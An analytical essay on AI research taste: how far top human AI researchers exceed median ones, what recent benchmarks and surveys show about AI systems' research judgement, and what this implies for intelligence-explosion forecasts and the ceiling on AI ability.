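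He also suspects that AI may move more slowly near the top of the human range than standard deviations imply. As an alternative, he proposes that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI's rank in a profession 20-fold. In a field of 2 million, the median employee would rank about 130,000th and the best few about 7th. AI would then need about a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute, or nearly three years, to go from the median employee's rank to that of the best few.

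In both versions, the time AI takes to reach the level of top researchers depends on how rare they are, not on how much more they achieve than others. A wide gap therefore adds no time in Greenblatt's approach, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

Direct measurements of taste give a different answer. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best AI systems' compute efficiency on their research tasks had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. AI would cross the AI Futures Model's 3.7-fold gap in about six months at the faster rate and about two years at the slower one. A hundredfold gap would take 20 months at the faster rate and nearly eight years at the slower one.

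It isn't clear which rate to use. The quality of the AI systems' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

### Replacing the weakest researchers first

In the AI Futures Model, AI systems first replace the researchers with the worst research taste, who contribute least. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly until AI passes the median researcher, and then much faster. The table shows this for the model's published gap and for a hundredfold gap, both measured between the median and the 99.9th percentile.

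| Researcher whose taste the AI matches | Company's average taste, gap of 3.7 | Company's average taste, gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.04x | 1.01x |
| Median | 1.12x | 1.10x |
| 90th percentile | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 99th percentile | 2.5x | 11x |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.4x | 33x |

With the wider gap, an AI system as good as the median researcher helps slightly less, because the people it replaces contributed little of the total. A system as good as the best researcher helps about ten times as much. So if a company gains only 10% from an AI system with median taste, we can't conclude that better systems will also add little.

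The need for human researchers can also stop the loop from sustaining itself. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measured growth in taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. By this calculation, a company could have AI with excellent taste but no self-sustaining loop, because it still needs human researchers.

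Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is more optimistic about a company that still depends on people. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if its model Claude never developed good taste, since people could spend their time setting directions while Claude did everything else. It also points out that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental.

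That argument seems right for a while. If setting directions takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does the rest of the work, the researcher can direct ten times as many projects. But the gain stops at tenfold unless AI also takes over some of the direction-setting. The extra projects also all need chips.

### Where are today's systems on the human range?

AI systems seem to be near the top of the human range on research problems with a clear score, but they may not yet match a typical experienced researcher on open-ended problems.

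The best evidence of high performance is still Claude Opus 5.5's result on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, where it used compute more efficiently than the best of about three experts per task. Anthropic reports an even larger advantage in getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

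AI systems are also getting better at predicting what an experiment will show, which saves compute because researchers can skip experiments with obvious results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones in the same run. Guessing the previous score gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. Models have closed about half the distance between those figures. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't give people the same test, so we can't compare the models with experts.

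Better choices about what to test have so far brought only small gains in automated research. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied an AI research agent that produces more candidate solutions than it can test. Adding a model that predicts which candidates are most promising raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting that model also run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729.

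Anthropic compared AI and human judgement more directly, using 129 real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude took a detour. It showed other Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

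Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If a researcher goes wrong in one decision out of ten, the comparison leaves out the other nine. The improvement between models is more informative, although sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way for each figure.

AI does worse when nobody can easily check the answer. On Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. The other models did no better than chance, partly because they gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question in its prompt, despite instructions not to. The benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals and measures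 agreement with researchers, who may be wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that human researchers in the same area later published. The proposals matched far fewer of the human ideas than a human research community would. This shortfall remained even with up to 17 times as many proposals, which suggests that a company can't make up for it by running more copies of the models. The models were fairly good at finding the directions that researchers pursued, but worse at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

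An AI system could have excellent taste and still make different choices from people. So Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, don't treat researchers' own choices of future work as the correct answers. They find that some of the models' departures from those choices are stable, and that different models share some of them.

Kanke avoided this problem by running the experiments. Six AI models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' favourite proposals were better than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than whichever proposal the model had written first. Kanke didn't compare the models with people either, and people might also struggle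 to rank five of their own ideas.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested the whole process by asking agents to write papers answering two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions rejected both papers. Another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers may have preferred their own approach, and more capable models have appeared since. But the result fits the other evidence that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what the research should be.

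So where an AI system falls on the human range depends on the task. A company might already prefer an AI system to most of its staff for improving a training recipe, but still want one of its best people to decide whether the recipe is worth improving.

### What forecasters expect once AI matches top researchers

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The two organizations asked them how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, which would require effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

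The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. METR also asked for forecasts assuming that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected that to happen by 2027.

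The experts reacted very differently to the hypothetical that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts apparently saw a big difference between doing a month-long project better than a person and being able to take over a researcher's job. A wide gap in research taste could be one reason for that view, but the experts weren't asked about it.

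The probabilities may also be low because the question was demanding. Both groups doubted that companies would start adding chips much faster, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software. If software provides half of normal progress and chips keep growing at their usual rate, software would have to improve five times as fast for overall progress to triple. In the survey's scenario, AI reached these milestones by 2027, which also left little time before the deadline. The figures are at best suggestive, because there were only 18 participants and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

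### When does each effect win?

A wide gap probably brings an intelligence explosion nearer if the best researchers mostly have a little more of some general ability that AI systems gain anyway as effective compute grows. A small increase in that ability would then greatly improve the research that AI systems do, as it does for people.

A wide gap probably delays an intelligence explosion if the best researchers owe their advantage to rare experience, such as having seen which ideas still work in huge training runs. AI systems would need similar experience, and companies can't produce much of it quickly.

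The effect of a wide gap also depends on how good AI already is. If AI only matches the median researcher, a wide gap means it may still have to improve a lot to match the best. If it has nearly caught up with the best, most of the delay is already over, and a wide gap mainly suggests that further improvement will bring large gains. AI seems to have nearly caught up with the best researchers in designing experiments for problems with a clear score, but not in choosing problems.

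Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, using settings that Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. They assumed that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and say it would be an upper bound if the skills they didn't measure improve more slowly.

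How much a slowly improving skill holds AI back depends on whether other skills can make up for it. An AI system that designs experiments brilliantly might do well even on problems that are only fairly promising. But if good experiments on the wrong problem are worthless, AI's skill at choosing problems limits its progress, and the gap that matters is the one between the median and best researchers in that skill. For instance, AI might now choose problems as well as the median researcher and double that ability every 14 months. It would then match the best human in 14 months if the gap is twofold, and in about three years if the gap is sixfold.

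A wide gap could also delay the start of an intelligence explosion and make it more abrupt. If AI moves from the median to the 99.9th percentile at a steady rate in standard deviations, the last quarter of that move raises a company's average taste by 38% when the gap is 3.7, but triples it when the gap is 100. A company with the wider gap might therefore see modest benefits from AI researchers for years and then have only months to prepare for very large ones.

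## Does the spread among humans show how much better AI could become?

Once AI matches the best human researcher, the spread among people matters mainly as a clue to how much better AI could become. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as top humans at choosing experiments. They see no sharply diminishing returns near the top of the human range, and no reason to think that people are close to the limits of general intelligence.

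How high this ceiling is matters a lot in their forecast, because they assume that choosing experiments N times as well makes progress N times as fast, even if nothing else about research improves. AI that matches the best human gives a progress multiplier of about 25. Better taste could raise that to only about 75 if the ceiling is 3 times the best human's taste, but to about 25,000 if the ceiling is 1,000 times.

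### A thousand Earths

Part of the case for a high ceiling relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted already. A pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for a few days will probably be there for days rather than centuries. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply similar reasoning to research ability, and guess that the best possible human researcher could be as far above today's top researchers as today's top researchers are above their more ordinary peers. They call this highly speculative, and are confident only that the limit probably isn't exactly at the best person alive.

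The analogy with the leaves is weak. If we come across them at a random moment in their existence, there is an even chance that they will last at least as long again as they already have. That calculation doesn't apply to the best living researcher, who isn't at a random point between the median researcher and the ceiling on ability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also imagine a thousand Earths, or a million. They suggest that someone among so many people would have perhaps ten times the taste of the best researcher on our Earth, and so could make the same progress with a tenth of the resources for experiments.

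We can check this if we assume that taste is lognormal and that each Earth has 2 million researchers, Greenblatt's figure for the size of the field. The first row of the table applies the AI Futures Model's 3.7-fold gap to the whole field. The other rows use 12-fold and 33-fold gaps, rough estimates of how far the best frontier researchers exceed the global median.

| Median to 99.9th percentile | Best of 1,000 Earths, relative to the best of one | Best of a million Earths, relative to the best of one |
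|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 1.7x | 2.6x |
| 12x | 2.7x | 6x |
| 33x | 4x | 13x |

A tenfold improvement requires a wide gap between the best researchers and the rest, as well as a population close to that of a million Earths. For a thousand Earths to be enough, the best researcher would have to become about 2.2 times as good with every tenfold increase in population, which implies a heavier tail than a lognormal distribution has. The AI Futures Project's survey of 12 people doesn't support that, since their answers implied that taste rises about as fast near the top as it does lower down.

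The lack of any visible levelling off among humans is also only weak evidence that the limit is far away. Suppose taste is lognormal and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median, but nobody can be more than 5 standard deviations above the median. That ceiling is only 2.2 times the taste of the best researcher in a thousand. Without it, only about one person in 3.5 million would exceed that level, so a survey of any AI company would look the same with or without the ceiling. We can infer from the human range that the limit isn't just above the median researcher, but not whether it is 3 or 1,000 times the level of the best.

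Kokotajlo and Lifland's better argument is that human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. AI developers can change a network's size, design and way of learning, while a thousand Earths would only produce more people. This argument doesn't rely on the spread among researchers, but it also doesn't give an estimate of how much better AI could become. They admit this by comparing themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

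### Nine standard deviations

The AI Futures Model must estimate taste far above the human range, because its superintelligent AI researcher is about 9 standard deviations above the median. The model multiplies taste by 3.7 for roughly every 3 standard deviations, so this researcher's taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether someone at that level could find research ideas 50 times as good. We can't check the estimate against real people, because on a bell curve only about one person in 9 billion billion is that far above the median.

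An additive rule fits the same two human data points. If every 3 standard deviations add 2.7 to the median's taste of 1, instead of multiplying it by 3.7, then 9 standard deviations give about 9 times the median rather than 50. The survey of 12 people slightly favours multiplication within the human range, but it provides no evidence on whether multiplication continues outside it.

The forecasters replied that the full model puts a limit on taste, so taste grows more slowly than in the simple formula as it approaches that limit. They consider the formula a good approximation around the human range. The choice of limit is a judgement, since nobody has measured a researcher anywhere near it. It has little effect on whether a taste-only singularity starts, and mainly determines how far the acceleration goes. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, some simulations go from a superhuman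 AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion fades and AI needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

AI might also run out of software improvements before it reaches the limit on taste. At the AI Futures Model's median rate, going from the best human's taste to 1,000 times that level takes about 40 doublings of effective compute, or a trillionfold increase. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model allows software to become a trillion times as efficient as it was then. Epoch AI's GATE model allows only a 10,000-fold improvement, a limit Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. With a fixed stock of chips, 10,000-fold better software would raise taste only about tenfold. So even if minds with a thousand times the best human's taste are possible, a software intelligence explosion could stop well short of them.

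### The shortest possible experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of taste suggests another limit. A researcher with 1,000 times the taste of an expert who needed 40 hours of chip time would match the expert's result in 2.4 minutes. But if training the final model takes two hours, even a researcher who knew the answer in advance would need those two hours, and so could be at most 20 times as efficient as the expert.

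Longer research programmes leave more room for AI to outperform human researchers. If a company spends a year testing thousands of ideas to find one that it could have tested in an afternoon, a perfect researcher could save nearly all of that effort. A thousandfold advantage is possible only where the best human teams use at least a thousand times as much computing power as they would if they knew what to try. That seems plausible for finding something like the transformer, but not for adjusting a training recipe that already works.

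The comparison doesn't work for discoveries that people would never make, because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland note, AI would then be infinitely faster than humans. They treat very large multipliers as a kind of average over such cases and more ordinary ones. They also point out that Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. This shows how far the ceiling on ability can be above the human range, but a chess program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, while AI researchers have to pay for their experiments.

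### Taste that goes out of date

*You can't skip exploration* treats research taste as capital that researchers build up through experience and that loses value over time. Some qualities of good researchers, such as open-mindedness and careful planning, transfer between fields. But knowing which experiments are worth running takes experience in the particular field, and that knowledge goes out of date as the field advances. In AI this can happen very quickly.

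Suppose a researcher gains 10 points of taste a year from her experiments and loses 20% of her points each year as the field moves on. She levels off at 50 points, where the gains and losses are equal. If the field starts moving twice as fast and she runs no more experiments than before, she loses 40% a year and levels off at 25. An intelligence explosion would make the field move much faster without adding many chips for experiments, so it could erode the taste that drives it.

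On this view, taste settles at a level that depends on how many experiments researchers can learn from, how much they learn from each, and how soon the lessons stop being useful. People who think the number of experiments is the main constraint can reasonably expect AI to end up only modestly better than top human teams, which already pool many people's experience.

*You can't skip exploration* makes a weaker claim, that the ceiling is unclear. AI systems have advantages in acquiring taste, since copies can share everything they observe and think much longer about each result. They can also learn from records of people's research, as GPT-4.1 did from past comparisons between ideas.

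So the account supports a high ceiling if today's best researchers are limited by how few experiments one person can follow, and a low one if they already learn most of what can be learned from a company's experiments. The spread among researchers doesn't show which is true, because people at the same company have similar amounts of experience and access to many of the same results.

### Ideas that nobody else could reach

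Returns to intelligence might also be greater above the human range. Thousands of researchers have already looked for the ideas that people can find, but the first AI system to surpass everyone would easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before it to find.

Davidson finds this argument interesting and suggests testing it on the very best humans. If it is right, the benefit of having fewer rivals for the hardest ideas should grow as researchers approach the top. Davidson proposes comparing a company's best researcher with its tenth best, rather than with the median as Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey did. He guesses that this would increase his estimate of how much a more capable AI system speeds up research.

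Under a lognormal distribution, if a company made up of the best of 1,000 researchers is 6.25 times as fast as one made up of median researchers, it should be about 1.6 times as fast as one made up of the tenth best. Answers well above 1.6 would suggest that returns are rising. The survey of 12 people made a similar comparison, between the best and the 90th percentile, and found no such rise.

However, a test based on humans could easily miss the effect. The best and tenth-best researchers are probably so similar that few ideas are within reach of only one. An AI system far above both might find many ideas that neither could. But it would gradually use those ideas up, as people did with the easier ones, so the boost would last only if AI kept getting better.

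### Chimpanzees, Turing and chips

Older arguments for an intelligence explosion rely less on differences between researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats the human range as narrow because people all have nearly the same brain design. He puts more weight on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the change evolved in a few million years without deliberate design, yet only humans build computers. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that returns to better brains were not falling steeply when humans appeared.

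The argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans doesn't depend on some researchers being better than others. But Paul Christiano objects in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could have improved that ability a lot. AI companies already try hard to make their systems good at research, so they may have no such easy gain left. Humans also build on what earlier generations learned, so some of the gap comes from culture rather than from better brains.

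In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers makes the more general assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows about elevenfold over 25 generations. But if each percentage gain is half the previous one, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

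Chalmers supports the assumption partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their abilities were not so different, but Turing helped to invent the computer. This is an early version of the argument from the spread among researchers, and it has the same weakness. Turing was one person working before anyone else had made his discoveries, so his example is little evidence of whether later gains in ability would be equally productive.

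In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth Chalmers needs is unlikely to last, because ideas get harder to find, progress runs into bottlenecks, and physical resources are limited. For example, it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

That example is less damaging than it sounds. The number of researchers doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of research effort brought roughly five doublings of density. If software progress were like that, r would be about 5, far more than an intelligence explosion requires. Ideas can get much harder to find while each doubling of effort still produces several doublings of output. Thorstad's general point still counts against Chalmers, since a high return at one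 stage doesn't guarantee a high return later.

### What a narrow gap would leave open

If the best AI researchers turned out to be only 1.5 times as good as typical ones, we would need to know why before judging how much better AI could become. The gap might be narrow because people have reached the ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where almost any adult can match the world's best player because both play perfectly. Or it might be narrow because humans are built alike, as in a 100-metre final, where the fastest sprinters finish close together but a motorcycle would easily beat them all.

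A wide gap among humans doesn't guarantee that AI could become much better than the best of them, either. If the median contestant in a quiz gets 2 questions out of 10 right and the winner gets all 10, the winner's score is five times the median, but no one could score higher.

The Lindy argument and the thousand Earths argument both assume that the best people are far ahead of the rest, so a narrow gap would weaken them. It would not weaken the arguments about chimpanzees or other possible designs for minds.

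An intelligence explosion might not require AI to become much better than the best human researcher anyway. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into tasks and assumes that AI can do a growing share of them. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and people, AI has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that they don't limit overall progress. It also has to produce more research per chip on the tasks it has already taken over.

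Researcher quality matters in this model because some tasks are beyond weaker AI systems, however many copies run. Tadepalli considers it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But an explosion in the model doesn't require AI to do any single task better than the best person, because running more copies on the same chips is enough. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training, which could make an explosion less likely.

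METR's simpler forecast also has no taste term. In most of its simulations, AI software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, partly because the supply of chips grows.

We will probably learn more about the ceiling by testing AI systems than by studying human researchers further. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks so that the best achievable score is far above what experts reach, and on most of them the only limit is a theoretical one set by the data. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 may already be close to the best human in a thousand. If AI's taste keeps doubling every three months, it will be ten times that person's in less than a year. If the trend flattens well before then, the reason may be that the ceiling is low. Another possible explanation is that the AI systems already need little more chip time than it takes to train the final model, in which case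 the benchmark would have reached its own limit.
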